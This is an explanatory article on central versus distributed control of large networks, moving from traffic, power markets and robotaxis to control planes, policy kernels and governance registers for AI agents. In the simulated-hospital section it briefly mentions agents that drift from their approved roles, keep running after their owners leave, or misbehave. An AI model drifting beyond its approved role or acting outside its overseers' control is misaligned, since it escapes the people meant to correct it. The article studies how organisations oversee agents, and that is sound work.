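# Central control and distributed design in large AI-enabled networks: whose goals they serve and what they ask of people

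## What central and distributed control mean

Road traffic, electricity grids, fleets of driverless taxis (robotaxis) and groups of AI agents are all networks of many connected machines, programs and people. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that works on a task by taking actions, such as using tools or messaging other agents. A network is AI-enabled when AI software makes a large share of its operating decisions. Here, as in engineering, a program "decides" when its output determines what happens next, which doesn't imply that it wants or understands anything.

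Under central control, one body or program holds the network's information, pursues one stated objective and directs the parts. Under distributed design, the parts make their own decisions using local information, feedback and exchanges with other parts. In a mixed design, a central body or program makes some decisions, usually about rules and emergency limits, and the parts make the rest.

A city could control its traffic signals centrally, locally or through a mix of the two. One computer could read every road detector and set every light. Each junction could instead time its own lights from the queues approaching it, and perhaps send the next junction a count of departing cars. Or the city could set the shortest green for pedestrians and the longest red for anyone, and let each junction choose its timings within those limits.

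### Controllers, objectives and feedback

A household thermostat is a simple example that has all the working parts of a control system. Someone sets the dial to 20 degrees. This temperature is the objective, the quantity or outcome that a decision-maker tries to achieve. Engineers call such a target value a setpoint. A sensor measures the room's temperature. The controller, which turns information into action, compares the measurement with the setpoint and switches the heater on if the room is too cold. The heater warms the room, the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats.

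Feedback means measuring a result and using the measurement to correct the next action. It doesn't guarantee a steady result. A thermostat that can only switch the heater on or off lets the temperature drift above and below the target, while one that varies the heat according to how far the temperature is from the target keeps it steadier.

If a timer replaced the thermostat and ran the boiler from six until eight every morning, the boiler would run as long on a warm day as on a cold one, because the controls would receive no measurement of the temperature. Engineers call this open-loop control, and the thermostat's arrangement closed-loop control. A traffic signal with a fixed plan for the morning rush is open-loop, while one that stays green for as long as a detector registers approaching cars is closed-loop.

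Central and distributed designs differ in where the measurements go, how long they take to get there and whose target the controller compares them with. Both can use feedback, so its presence doesn't distinguish them. A single thermostat has one controller, one target and one place where the information arrives, so it is about as central as a system can be, and it runs entirely on feedback. In a block of forty flats, a thermostat in each flat makes forty small loops, while a single computer in the basement that reads forty sensors and sets forty valves makes one big loop. Both arrangements correct their own errors. Forty timers, one in each flat, would be distributed but have no feedback.

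### Objective, information and decision

Suppose the landlord of those flats locks every dial at 19 degrees. Each of the forty thermostats still switches its own heater using its own sensor, but one person has chosen the temperature for everybody. The heating may or may not count as "centralised", because in ordinary use the word covers three separate things: who sets the objective, who holds the information and who decides.

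Control theorists have done most to separate information from decision. The classical theory of optimisation, as *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) describes it, presupposes that someone can acquire all the information about a system, either by gathering it in one place or by sending it to every decision-maker. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, define the central case as a single controller that remembers everything it has observed and done. Their decentralised case has several controllers with different information. Who knows what, and when, they call the information structure. For controller $i$ at time $t$ they write

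$$\{Y^i_{1:t}, U^i_{1:t-1}\} \subseteq I^i_t \subseteq \{\mathbf{Y}_{1:t}, \mathbf{U}_{1:t-1}\}$$

where $Y$ stands for observations, $U$ for actions and $I$ for the information available. A controller has at least its own history and at most everybody's.

Distributed controllers can have very different amounts of information in common. They may share everything at once, share it after a fixed delay, pool it at regular intervals or never share it. If junctions exchanged every detector reading instantly, each would hold the same information as a control centre, even though no centre existed.

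In Mahajan and Mannan's model, however, all the controllers serve a single objective. They maximise $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t R_t\right]$, the expected total of a shared reward $R_t$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, two devices share a communication channel. Each device knows whether it has a packet of data waiting but cannot observe the other's buffer, and it learns only one step later whether the other transmitted. Each attempt subtracts $c$ from the shared reward and each success adds $r$, so a lone transmission on an idle channel yields $r - c$ and a collision yields $-2c$. The devices hold different information and decide separately, but whoever wrote the reward set the objective for both. Dynamic programming, the step-by-step method that solves the single-controller case, does not carry over directly, because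 how well one device's choice turns out depends on the rule the other follows.

Local and global objectives can also differ. Belabbas (2011), in *Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and information flow*, argues that a full theory must allow for parts that know only some of the common goal. When a group of vehicles should settle into a particular formation, the global objective is the whole shape, and each vehicle's local or "selfish" objective is to keep set distances from a few others. The vehicles will form the shape if the designer assigns enough distances, but with too few, they can all meet their local objectives and still form the wrong one. Belabbas calls the problem well-posed when meeting all the local objectives is enough to meet the global one. A power grid poses a similar problem because its global objective is to stay stable around a desired operating point, but it is not feasible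 to give every part a complete picture of the grid.

Those local objectives are still parts of one goal that a designer divided up. People bring objectives that nobody derived from that goal. A traffic signal programmed to keep its queue short is carrying out part of the city's plan, but a driver in that queue is trying to get to a meeting.

A robotaxi fleet has one objective, set by its owner, but many points of decision. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), citing the news site Semafor, put the fleet at roughly 4,000 by October. The company chooses what the fleet is for, while software on board each car does the driving. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the software can contact remote staff for help, for instance to confirm which lane a row of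 cones closes, but it remains in control throughout. Information is partly centralized, since each car senses its own street but the staff can view and rewind its camera feeds.

How much the cars decide for themselves is disputed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the staff's answers as advice that the software can use or reject. The safety engineer Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that a car can be "in charge" of the driving while a human performs part of it. At least one case supports him. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The software could have rejected the advice but acted on it, so the human seems to have made part of that decision.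 How often this happens is unknown, because all seven companies that the senator questioned refused to disclose how frequently their staff step in. Aurora, which automates trucks, limits its staff to giving information and advice, while Tesla's staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

The European electricity market has the opposite arrangement, with many objectives and one calculation. Generators and buyers each want a good price, and they send orders for the next day to their power exchange. The exchanges and grid operators feed these orders and the network's limits into a program called EUPHEMIA, which the NEMO Committee, the body that represents Europe's designated exchanges, calls "one single algorithm". EUPHEMIA is a conventional optimisation program, not an AI model, but an AI system could divide the work in the same way. According to PCR PXs' *EUPHEMIA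 Public Description* (2024), it accepts and rejects orders to maximise total economic surplus without overloading any line. The surplus is the gain to buyers, plus the gain to sellers, plus the congestion rent, the money that arises when prices differ across a full line.

In one of that document's examples of the rule, sellers in one zone offer 100 megawatt-hours at €3 each, and buyers in another bid €30 each for 10. Each megawatt-hour sent across creates €27 of surplus, so with a big enough line the program would send all ten, for a gain of €270. If the line can carry only three in that period, the program sends three, for a gain of €81. Nobody at the centre needs to know why the buyers want the power or what the sellers plan to do with the money. The calculation now uses 15-minute periods instead of hourly ones, as Balkan Green Energy News' *European day ahead power market rolls out 15-minute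 trading intervals* (2025) describes.

American wholesale electricity markets divide the work in a similar way. In its guide to energy markets, FERC, the federal energy regulator, explains that power plant owners offer electricity for each hour of the next day, and the regional grid operator picks the lowest-cost mix that meets expected demand. The operator then adjusts the plan every few minutes as conditions change.

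Even here there is a central objective, which is to maximise surplus. The people who wrote the market rules chose it, while the bidders set the objectives that go into the calculation. Because the calculation adds up bids, it weights each purpose by the money behind it. Decisions are also divided, since a generator's owner decides what to offer and at what price, and the program determines whether the offer succeeds.

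### Five positions

People in and around a network relate to it in different ways, and a design that suits some may fail others. Five positions cover most cases, and a city's traffic includes people in all five.

A goal-setter decides what the network is for. For a city's traffic signals, this is the councillor or transport official who chooses whether they should cut total delay, keep buses punctual or make crossings safer. If nobody gives instructions and an engineer writes one of these goals into a formula, the engineer is also a goal-setter, perhaps without noticing. An operator approves, monitors or overrides the network's decisions, as staff in a traffic control centre do.

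Participants, such as commuters, cyclists and pedestrians, act inside the network for their own purposes. A managed person is someone whose actions the network assigns, steers or scores, such as a courier whose app hands out deliveries and rates the speed of each. An outsider is someone the network affects but who has no part in running or using it, such as a resident who doesn't drive and lives on a quiet street where a navigation program has begun to send overflow traffic from the main road.

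One person can hold several of these positions, even within a day. The courier, for example, becomes a participant when cycling home. Red lights direct all drivers, so every driver is a managed person to some degree, and the important difference is what they lose by refusing. A commuter who ignores a suggested turn may lose five minutes, while a courier who does so may lose work. Waymo's remote staff are operators, but they are also managed persons because their tasks arrive as requests from the cars' software.

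### Approving, watching and supervising

"Operator" covers two different jobs. Some operators must approve an action before it happens, which engineers often call having a human "in the loop". Others watch while the network acts and may step in, which is often called having a human "on the loop". The difference shows when the operator does nothing. If a tunnel closure needs an engineer's approval and the engineer is on the phone, the tunnel stays open. If a program can close the tunnel by itself while an engineer watches, the tunnel closes during the phone call, rightly or wrongly.

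Much of this work is supervisory control, in which a person instructs and monitors a computer that runs the feedback loop controlling the machine. The computer may run continuously while the person checks and adjusts it, or it may carry out one instruction, report back and wait for the next. The householder with the thermostat is a simple supervisor, who sets the dial and returns to it only if the room feels too hot or cold. In a larger system the supervisor also plans, programs the computer, diagnoses its faults and learns from what went wrong.

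The arrangement works well over long distances because the machine runs the fast loop itself, such as braking by its own sensors, and a slow connection delays only the supervisor's instructions. Waymo reports a median one-way delay between car and remote staff of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous level for remote advice.

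Waymo's staff do not fit neatly into either of the two jobs. They are advisers on call who do not watch any car continuously, and the software may act without their answer. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time for the fleet of 3,000, or one person to some 43 vehicles. Far more would be needed if each car had to have a constant watcher. Supervisory control can also be used with either central or distributed control. A traffic engineer can supervise one program that runs the whole city or a hundred that each run one junction.

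### What each design assumes

Each design makes assumptions about objectives, information and people. Those listed below need to be tested, since any of them may be false for a given network.

| Design | About objectives | About information | About people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | One body can state an objective that serves the people whom the network affects | The measurements that matter reach the centre in time | Operators can understand and correct the whole network; participants go along with its directions |
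| Distributed design | Local objectives, pursued side by side, add up to an acceptable result | Local measurements and exchanges between parts are enough | Participants and local operators have the time, skill and power to decide; somebody speaks for outsiders |
| Mixed design | People can agree on common rules and limits while their other aims differ | The centre can tell when a limit applies, and so can the parts | Everyone knows which decisions are theirs, including in an emergency |

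## The case for central control

Supporters of central control argue that distributed design, which relies on local objectives to produce an acceptable overall result, can produce a bad one even when every part does its own job well. They say a central body with measurements from the whole network can find a better arrangement and correct departures from it. They add that such a body can hold every part to the same rules, and that people know who is responsible when something goes wrong.

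### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example in 1920. Two roads connect the same two places, and carts spread out between them until both roads are equally hard to drive. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, recounts Pigou's point that moving a few carts from one road to the other might make the first much easier to drive while hardly affecting the second.

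Pigou gave no figures, but *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) uses a simple version of his example that includes them. In minutes, one road always takes 60, and the other takes 60 times the share of drivers on it. If half the drivers take the second road, they arrive in 30 minutes. Everyone on the first road would then save time by switching, and the second road stays quicker until every driver is on it. All of them then take 60 minutes, and nobody can arrive sooner by going back.

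A central planner could do better by splitting the drivers. If a share $x$ of them takes the second road, the average journey in minutes is

$$60(1-x) + 60x \cdot x = 60(1 - x + x^2)$$

which is lowest, at 45, when $x$ is one half. Half the drivers take 60 minutes, as before, and the other half take 30. Free choice therefore costs 60/45, or 4/3, as much as the best plan.

When the last of 1,000 drivers joins the second road, the travel time there rises from 59.94 minutes to 60. That driver gains nothing, because the first road also takes 60 minutes, but delays the other 999 by almost an hour in total. Each driver compares the journey times correctly but doesn't count the delay to everyone else.

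Computer scientists call this ratio the price of anarchy. It is the total travel time when no driver can arrive sooner by changing only their own route, divided by the total at the system optimum, the arrangement with the best total result across all users. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that if the delay on each road rises linearly with its traffic, the ratio never exceeds 4/3 on a network of any size, which is the ratio in Pigou's two-road example.

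Their proof divides the traffic into two halves. The delay on a road is $ax + b$, where $x$ is its traffic. Under free choice, all the routes in use between the same two places have equal delays. At the system optimum, one more driver would instead add the same total time on every route in use between them. On each road, that driver adds $2ax + b$, which is the driver's own delay plus the delay caused to others. If the traffic on every road falls to half its free-choice level, this added time becomes $ax + b$, the same as the original delay. The halved pattern is therefore the best possible one for half the traffic, and its total travel time is at least a quarter of the original. Each driver in the other half then adds at least as much total time as an original journey took, so together they add at least half the original total. No plan for the full traffic can therefore take less than three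 quarters of the time that free choice takes. In the two-road example, the first half contributes 15 minutes to the average and the second half 30, which gives 45.

The theorem also requires that each driver be a negligible share of the traffic, that everyone travel however bad the roads are, and that drivers know the journey times and take the quickest route. If delays rise more steeply than a straight line, the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose the second road takes 60 minutes times the fourth power of the share of drivers on it. Drivers who choose freely still all take that road and spend 60 minutes on it. The best plan sends about 67% of drivers that way. They arrive in 12 minutes, and the average across all drivers falls to about 28 minutes.

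An opponent of central control can use the same theorem, because it also limits what a planner can gain. If delays rise in a straight line with traffic, perfect routing saves at most a quarter of the total travel time. Real cities may have less to gain. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate that puts an upper bound on Singapore's price of anarchy at between 1.11 and 1.22. On that estimate, perfect central routing would cut the city's total travel time by at most 18%.

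### What a centre can see

If a central computer has every reading from a city's junctions and can set every traffic light, it can copy whatever the junctions would have done by themselves. Its best plan therefore cannot be worse than theirs and may be better. The same argument applies to any network whose parts share one objective, but only if the readings arrive in time and the computer can work out the best plan before conditions change. A central controller can also check one part's work before the others rely on it, and researchers have measured the effect of this checking in groups of AI agents.

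A view of the whole also matters to the people who build a network, because a new road can make every driver slower, as Braess discovered. In Roughgarden and Tardos's version, put here into minutes, two routes cross a city. Each has one stretch that always takes 60 minutes and another that takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers using it. The drivers split evenly between the routes, so each trip takes 90 minutes.

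The city then opens a very short link that lets drivers use both variable stretches and avoid both fixed ones. The first drivers to try it need only 60 minutes, so others follow. Once everyone has switched, the journey takes 120 minutes, and going back to an old route would take just as long.

An engineer who looked only at the new link would see that many drivers used it. To learn that closing it would save everybody half an hour, the engineer would have to compare travel times across the city before and after it opened. Roughgarden and Tardos mention evidence that new roads have also lengthened travel times in congested cities.

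### Tolls instead of commands

Drivers can reach the even split without anyone telling them where to go. Pigou's own remedy was a tax on the busier road, though he warned that it "must be rightly chosen". The efficient toll equals the delay that one more vehicle causes to all those already on the road. McDonald writes it as

$$\text{toll} = V \frac{dC}{dV}$$

where $V$ is the traffic and $dC/dV$ is the amount by which each extra vehicle lengthens everyone's trip. On the second road at the even split, this is one half times 60, or 30 minutes' worth of money. If every driver values an hour at €12, the toll is €6. The second road then costs 30 minutes plus the equivalent of another 30, the first road costs 60, and nobody gains by switching.

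Average travel time falls to 45 minutes, but drivers are no better off at first, because each still gives up 60 minutes' worth of time or money. Whoever collects the toll receives the whole saving, an average of 15 minutes' worth per driver, and drivers benefit only if the collector returns it or spends it on something they want. The toll is also harder to set and defend when drivers value their time differently.

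In 1924 the economist Frank Knight argued that a private owner would charge the efficient toll without any public authority. If a share $x$ of drivers use the second road, the owner can charge each of them at most the value of the time it saves, $60 - 60x$ minutes' worth. Revenue, $60x(1-x)$, is highest when $x$ is one half, which again makes the toll 30 minutes' worth. An owner who cares only about profit would therefore produce the system optimum. Pigou dropped the example from the next edition of his book. But Knight's result depends on the free, uncongested road, which stops the owner from charging more. Someone who owned both roads would have no such competitor. Most roads are also congested and have no private owner charging tolls.

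Defenders of central control answer that someone must still set the toll. *The Transition from Pigou's Ideas on Road Pricing to Their Application* (2020) traces economists' arguments since the 1920s over how roads should be priced and by whom. Setting tolls also requires knowledge of the whole network. In 1956, as McDonald recounts, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed that every congested road needs its own toll. They also concluded that if a city can charge on only some roads, the formula above gives the wrong answer. The best toll is higher where congested free roads feed the toll road, and lower where free roads compete with it. Another economist, Walters, noted in 1954 that the ideal charge would vary by road and time of day, but suggested a simple daytime licence for central London, almost exactly what London introduced in 2003.

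A designer can also influence drivers by slowing some roads, for instance with longer red lights. In *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012) worked out the best way to do this for two parallel roads where delay rises linearly with traffic. Their method lowers the worst-case ratio of total travel time under selfish routing to the optimum from 4/3 to about 1.19, even though the designer sets the added delays before knowing how many drivers will come.

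Both methods leave the choice of route to the driver, so they are mixed designs. They weaken the case for commanding each vehicle, but someone at the centre still has to choose total travel time as the goal and adjust the roads accordingly.

### Control planes for AI agents

In 2026 companies are applying the same reasoning to their AI agents. A control plane is a central layer of software that registers an organisation's agents, monitors them and enforces policy on them. Charlotte Dunlap of the research firm GlobalData, quoted in the technology news site Verdict, says companies want one because they are struggling to manage hundreds or thousands of agents that different teams have built on different platforms. She says most don't have a clear view of which agents they have, what the agents are for or what they are allowed to do. IBM, Salesforce and ServiceNow offer a layer above all the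 agents, while Microsoft and Oracle build the controls into their own platforms. A company that uses several such platforms could therefore end up with several centres of control.

In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) argue for one set of rules. They all work for SuperAgentX AI, a company in this business. They say organisations now write rules about access, approvals and data protection separately into each application, so they duplicate the rules and enforce them unevenly. In their design, every significant action goes through one program, the policy kernel. The kernel puts each request into a standard form (who is acting, what the action is, what it affects and in what circumstances) and compares it with the organisation's policies. It then allows the action, denies it or holds it until a person approves. If policies conflict, a denial overrides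 a requirement for approval, which overrides a permission. The kernel denies anything that no policy covers.

In one of their examples, a policy requires the finance director to approve any purchase order above 1 million. When a request for 1.5 million arrives, the automated work stops until the director decides. The rule applies to every agent, whoever built it, much as a city can set a minimum green time for pedestrians at every junction.

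Preliminary evidence comes from the company's own tests, in which the prototype returned the expected decision in all nine basic cases and in 94.1% of 1,400 business scenarios. Checking a request typically took 3 milliseconds with 1,000 policies and 17 with 5,000. A tool that finds and removes personal data added more than two seconds. Raghav and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel cannot enforce a requirement that nobody has written down. Large organisations may also need several kernels in different places, which would make the centre itself a distributed system that has to keep its copies of the rules consistent.

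### Who answers for an agent

An AI agent can keep running, with access to sensitive records, after the person responsible for it has left. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes that a hospital keep one register of all its agents. Each entry would name an accountable owner and list what the agent may do, and every agent would have an expiry date. When an agent is retired, the system would automatically cancel its access. Further layers would limit the patient data that agents can see, shut down agents that misbehave and settle conflicts between them. For instance, an agent that plans discharges could not override one that checks medicines while a clinical risk remained unresolved.

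If an agent sends a patient home too early, a central record of who owns each agent lets the hospital find out whose it was. Accountability also requires owners to have the power to change what their agents do, but it does not require full central control, with one person or program running every agent. A city could let each junction time its own lights and still publish a list of the engineers responsible for them.

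No hospital has yet supplied data from using this framework, so Prakash and colleagues tested it by Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random events. They simulated six months at three invented hospitals that started with 4, 10 and 22 agents. They compared the full framework with no governance, a register alone, and a light version of the general AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute. They ran each of the 12 combinations of hospital and governance 1,000 times. Every simulated month, an agent might lose its owner (a base chance of 5%), drift from its approved role (8%) or have one of five other problems.

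In the simulation, the full framework reduced incidents by 56 to 63% compared with no governance. But the researchers chose how likely each problem was and how well each arrangement would detect it. They gave their own framework detection capabilities of 78 to 92%, compared with 25 to 50% for the light NIST version. The reduction follows from those assumptions, so it is weak evidence that a real hospital would see a similar one.

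The paper also reports that the overhead of central control grew faster than the number of agents $n$, at roughly $n^{1.3}$, so doubling the agents would multiply the overhead by about 2.5. The large hospital grew to about 40 agents, and the paper puts its overhead at roughly four times the small hospital's. These figures are rough, because the small hospital's starting number and growth rate imply that it had about 10 agents by then, and an exponent of 1.3 would make the difference about sixfold. Prakash and colleagues suggest that large medical centres may need to distribute their governance once they have several dozen agents.

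They also admit that central control could create single points of failure. In their model, the control plane had a 0.5% chance each month of an outage that cut its detection of problems by 70%. Incident rates rose about 2.8 times during these outages. That figure also follows from assumed inputs, but the Cloudflare outage, which disrupted many websites at once, showed that the danger is real.

### What the case assumes about people

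In Pigou's example, the planner's even split gives the lowest average travel time, but half the drivers gain nothing from it, and people who live beside the first road get traffic that free choice would have kept away. Both groups may reasonably prefer free choice. Calculating the lowest average does not settle whether the city should aim for it. Someone with a recognised right to decide that must do so, and the people affected need a way to challenge the decision.

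Central control also needs attentive operators. A policy kernel can hold a purchase order until the finance director approves it, but the director may approve it without reading it. Operators also have to maintain the registers and permissions. In the hospital simulation, there were 0.186 incidents per agent per month when the framework's rollout stalled partway, compared with 0.111 when it continued as planned.

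Finally, the planner must be able to direct the network's users or predict what they will do. Suppose the second of Pigou's roads had half its capacity, so that it took 120 minutes times the share of drivers on it. Half the drivers would use it, and everyone would take 60 minutes. A planner who doubled its capacity and expected no one to switch roads would forecast a 30-minute trip on it. Instead, drivers would switch from the first road until the second again took 60 minutes. Economists call this the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox. On real roads, as McDonald explains, extra capacity also attracts people who used to travel at other times or by other means, and some who would otherwise have stayed at home.

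## The case for distributed design

The planner in Pigou's example knew how quickly each road filled up, how many people were driving and what they all wanted. Supporters of distributed design doubt that anyone who runs a real network can know as much. They also doubt that one body can respond to everything that happens in it, and some think that trying to do so causes harm.

### Knowledge on the spot

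The economist Friedrich Hayek made the argument about knowledge during a dispute over socialist planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he accepted that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if one mind had all the relevant information and knew everyone's preferences. But he argued that nobody has that information, because it exists only as fragments, often contradictory, scattered among different people.

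Hayek allowed that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was more interested in what people know about their own time and place. For example, a shipper makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is not fully used. Such facts may be valuable only briefly. Hayek thought others could benefit from them only if the people who know them make the decisions or actively cooperate with whoever does.

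These people could report what they know to a central office, but such an office works largely from statistics, and compiling statistics means counting different things as if they were the same. Suppose a detector records 600 vehicles an hour on a shopping street. A courier who uses the street daily knows that a lorry blocks the left lane while it unloads at the bakery, except on Mondays, when the bakery is shut. The hourly count is accurate, but drivers can't use it to work out which lane to take at a given time.

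Hayek added that economic problems arise only because things change. If everything went as expected, a single plan would keep working. In practice, businesses keep goods flowing by making new arrangements every day, for example when one supplier replaces another that failed to deliver. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should make these decisions.

That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which Hayek argued prices provide. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers then use less tin or switch to a substitute, which raises the substitute's price, and the adjustment spreads. Very few of these people need to know why the price of tin rose. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

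However, a price reflects only what buyers and sellers pay for. Without a toll, Pigou's drivers pay nothing for the delay they cause one another, so even perfect knowledge of local conditions gives them no reason to avoid the busier road. Using dispersed knowledge doesn't always require dispersed calculation, either. In the European electricity market, generators and buyers express what they know in their bids, and one program determines who trades with whom.

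### Sixteen disturbances and four responses

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, approached the problem by counting. He defined variety as the number of different states that something can be in, or the logarithm of that number to base 2, which gives the variety in bits. Four states are 2 bits and sixteen are 4, because each extra bit doubles the number. His law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, is

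$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

where $V_D$ is the variety of the disturbances, $V_R$ the variety of the regulator's responses and $V_O$ the variety of the outcomes that remain, all in bits.

Suppose a main road needs 0 to 15 extra seconds of green light, in whole seconds, depending on the traffic. That makes 16 possible disturbances, or 4 bits of variety. The controller can add 0, 4, 8 or 12 seconds, which makes four responses, or 2 bits. Under the law, at least 2 bits of variety, or four different outcomes, must remain. The controller can achieve this minimum by always choosing the longest extension that doesn't exceed the need, which leaves the green light 0, 1, 2 or 3 seconds too short. A controller with a single fixed plan would leave all 16 outcomes, and one that always gave the exact time would need 16 settings.

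The law holds only if, for any fixed response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. The example meets this condition. A 4-second extension, for instance, leaves the light 1 second short when the road needs 5 seconds and 2 seconds short when it needs 6. Under this condition, each response can produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so four responses can produce that outcome for at most four disturbances. With four responses, sixteen disturbances must therefore lead to at least four different outcomes.

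If the condition doesn't hold, a regulator may manage with fewer responses. Suppose drivers don't notice when a green light is up to 3 seconds short, and the city groups all shortages and excesses into bands of 4 seconds. Each outcome then covers four disturbances for any given response, which removes 2 more bits. The minimum falls to $4 - 2 - 2 = 0$ bits, so all 16 disturbances can lead to one acceptable outcome. *The Law of Requisite Variety* accounts for this kind of reduction with a buffering term, $K$, and gives the limit as $V_D - V_R - K$. A long turning lane is a physical buffer, because it can hold a few extra cars without a change to the lights.

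People sometimes use Ashby's law to argue against central control, saying that a city produces more situations than a control room has plans for. Suppose a city has 100 junctions, and each independently faces one of 16 situations. The total variety is 400 bits. If the control room chooses among 1,024 plans for the whole city, it has 10 bits of response, and at least 390 bits of variety remain.

But the law doesn't determine where the regulator must be. A central computer that can give each junction any of 16 settings has the full 400 bits, and so do 100 separate controllers with 16 settings each. Every time the lights change, the central computer would have to receive 400 bits of readings and send 400 bits of instructions, which is 50 bytes each way, about as much data as a short text message. So the law is a weak objection to using a central computer to time traffic lights.

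It works better as an objection to relying on a person to correct that computer. An operator who can choose one of 16 instructions each time the lights change supplies 4 bits, and so can make up for the computer's mistakes only if they are rare or similar. A distributed design can also fail despite having enough variety. A hundred controllers may each have the right settings available and still send queues of traffic toward one another's lights.

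### The person at the top

The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam applied similar reasoning to organisations. He defines complexity as the amount of information needed to describe what something does, which depends on the scale of the description. From a distance, an ancient army on the march is easy to describe because its soldiers all do the same thing. A crowd wandering about is hard to describe person by person, but from far away nothing seems to happen. When many parts act together, they have a large effect, and the behaviour of each part becomes simpler.

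In *Making Things Work*, Bar-Yam (2004) considers an ideal hierarchy in which people communicate only with their boss and their own staff. A worker who wants to do something with a colleague in the next office must ask the boss, who tells the colleague. If they have different bosses, the request goes further up. Any action involving widely separated parts of the organisation therefore has to go through the chief executive. Bar-Yam concludes that the organisation's large-scale behaviour cannot be more complex than that one person.

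A hierarchy can do a great deal if the work is simple or repetitive. A Roman commander could direct thousands of soldiers because they needed few separate orders. In an early Ford factory, each worker repeated one simple task, but the tasks differed between workers, so managers had to give more instructions and could each supervise fewer people. A network isn't limited by how much any one member can direct. No neuron directs the brain, and the brain does far more complex things than any neuron can.

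Bar-Yam tries to quantify the limit. He estimates that a video of everything a person does in a day would fill about ten DVDs, or 400 gigabits, and treats this as the most information anyone would need to describe a chief executive's day. This figure is too high to be useful, because most of what a camera records isn't a decision. If the 100 junctions above change their lights once a minute, they need 576,000 bits of instructions a day, so by Bar-Yam's measure one person could direct nearly 700,000 such cities. The real limit must be far lower, but he doesn't measure it.

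A controller can also get around the ceiling by setting a rule instead of making each decision. A traffic manager can program every junction to clear its longest queue first, which produces a pattern across the city that the manager could not have worked out. The detailed decisions happen at the junctions, though, so Bar-Yam's claim still holds for the decisions the manager makes, but not for everything that follows from the manager's rule.

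More complexity is not always better. If a flood is coming and everybody has to leave by the northern roads, the city needs a simple action on a large scale, which one person can order. Bar-Yam says complexity and scale should both match the problem, much as a wolf's four legs suit running while human hands suit finer work. He says real organisations mix hierarchies with networks, and rejects the fashionable belief that self-organisation can achieve any objective.

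### Helbing's three flaws

Hayek, Ashby and Bar-Yam were concerned with what a centre can know and do. Dirk Helbing, a physicist who studies social systems, thinks a centre can also harm the people it directs. *From remote-controlled to self-controlled citizens* (Helbing, 2017) is mainly about governments and companies that use personal data to steer behaviour, and in it he identifies three flaws in such top-down control.

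One argument for distributed design is that micromanagement overrides the cultural cues people use to organise themselves in families, firms and voluntary groups. On a narrow hill, for example, drivers may have a habit of letting the uphill car go first. If a program starts directing each car, new drivers may never learn the habit and so may not have it to fall back on when the program fails.

Helbing also says that influencing people's decisions narrows the variety of their choices and weakens the "wisdom of the crowd", the tendency of a group's average estimate to be better than most of its members' estimates. Suppose four residents estimate that a new bus route will take 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, and it actually takes 36. Their individual errors average 10 minutes, but their average estimate of 35 is off by only 1 minute because the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel.

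Now suppose the city first publishes a forecast of 45 minutes, and each resident moves halfway towards it. The estimates become 32.5, 37.5, 42.5 and 47.5. The average individual error falls to 5.75 minutes, but the average estimate is now 40, so the group's error rises from 1 minute to 4. An accurate forecast of 36 would have reduced the group's error to half a minute. The harm depends on how good the centre's information is, and on whether people's own errors would have cancelled out.

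The remaining flaw is the loss of diversity. Helbing compares a society to an ecosystem, in which losing many species can upset the rest. If people pursue different goals and try different methods, someone is more likely to have a solution already when conditions change. He adds that there is no scientific way to choose the one quantity that a central ruler should maximise. He also predicts that the loss of diversity will lead to political instability, collapse and war, but his evidence for these predictions is thin. For instance, he notes that political satisfaction has fallen in many places while governments and companies have used more data, but much else changed over the same years.

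Helbing concedes that many people credit Singapore's top-down government with speeding up its development, and that China builds large infrastructure projects quickly. But he thinks such benefits are short-term, and points to China's abandoned shopping malls and badly polluted cities.

People can also lose variety without government control. If most drivers choose the same navigation app, its designers influence all their routes. Helbing likewise warns that whoever builds the filters for information decides what others see. He wants people to be able to choose their own filters, and he prefers local decisions where they work, as with traffic lights that respond to the cars around them.

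He also describes Nervousnet, a phone-based network that he and his colleagues were developing. The plan was for users to build and manage the network themselves. They could turn each of about ten phone sensors on or off, choose how often the app recorded, and keep the measurements to themselves or share them anonymously. These controls give people more power than a vote on what a central database should do, because anyone who disagrees with a project can stop supplying data to it.

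### Roles and checks for AI agents

Developers usually correct AI models one at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) compare this to a parent correcting a child and say it cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which roles, norms and mutual checks would keep agents' behaviour acceptable.

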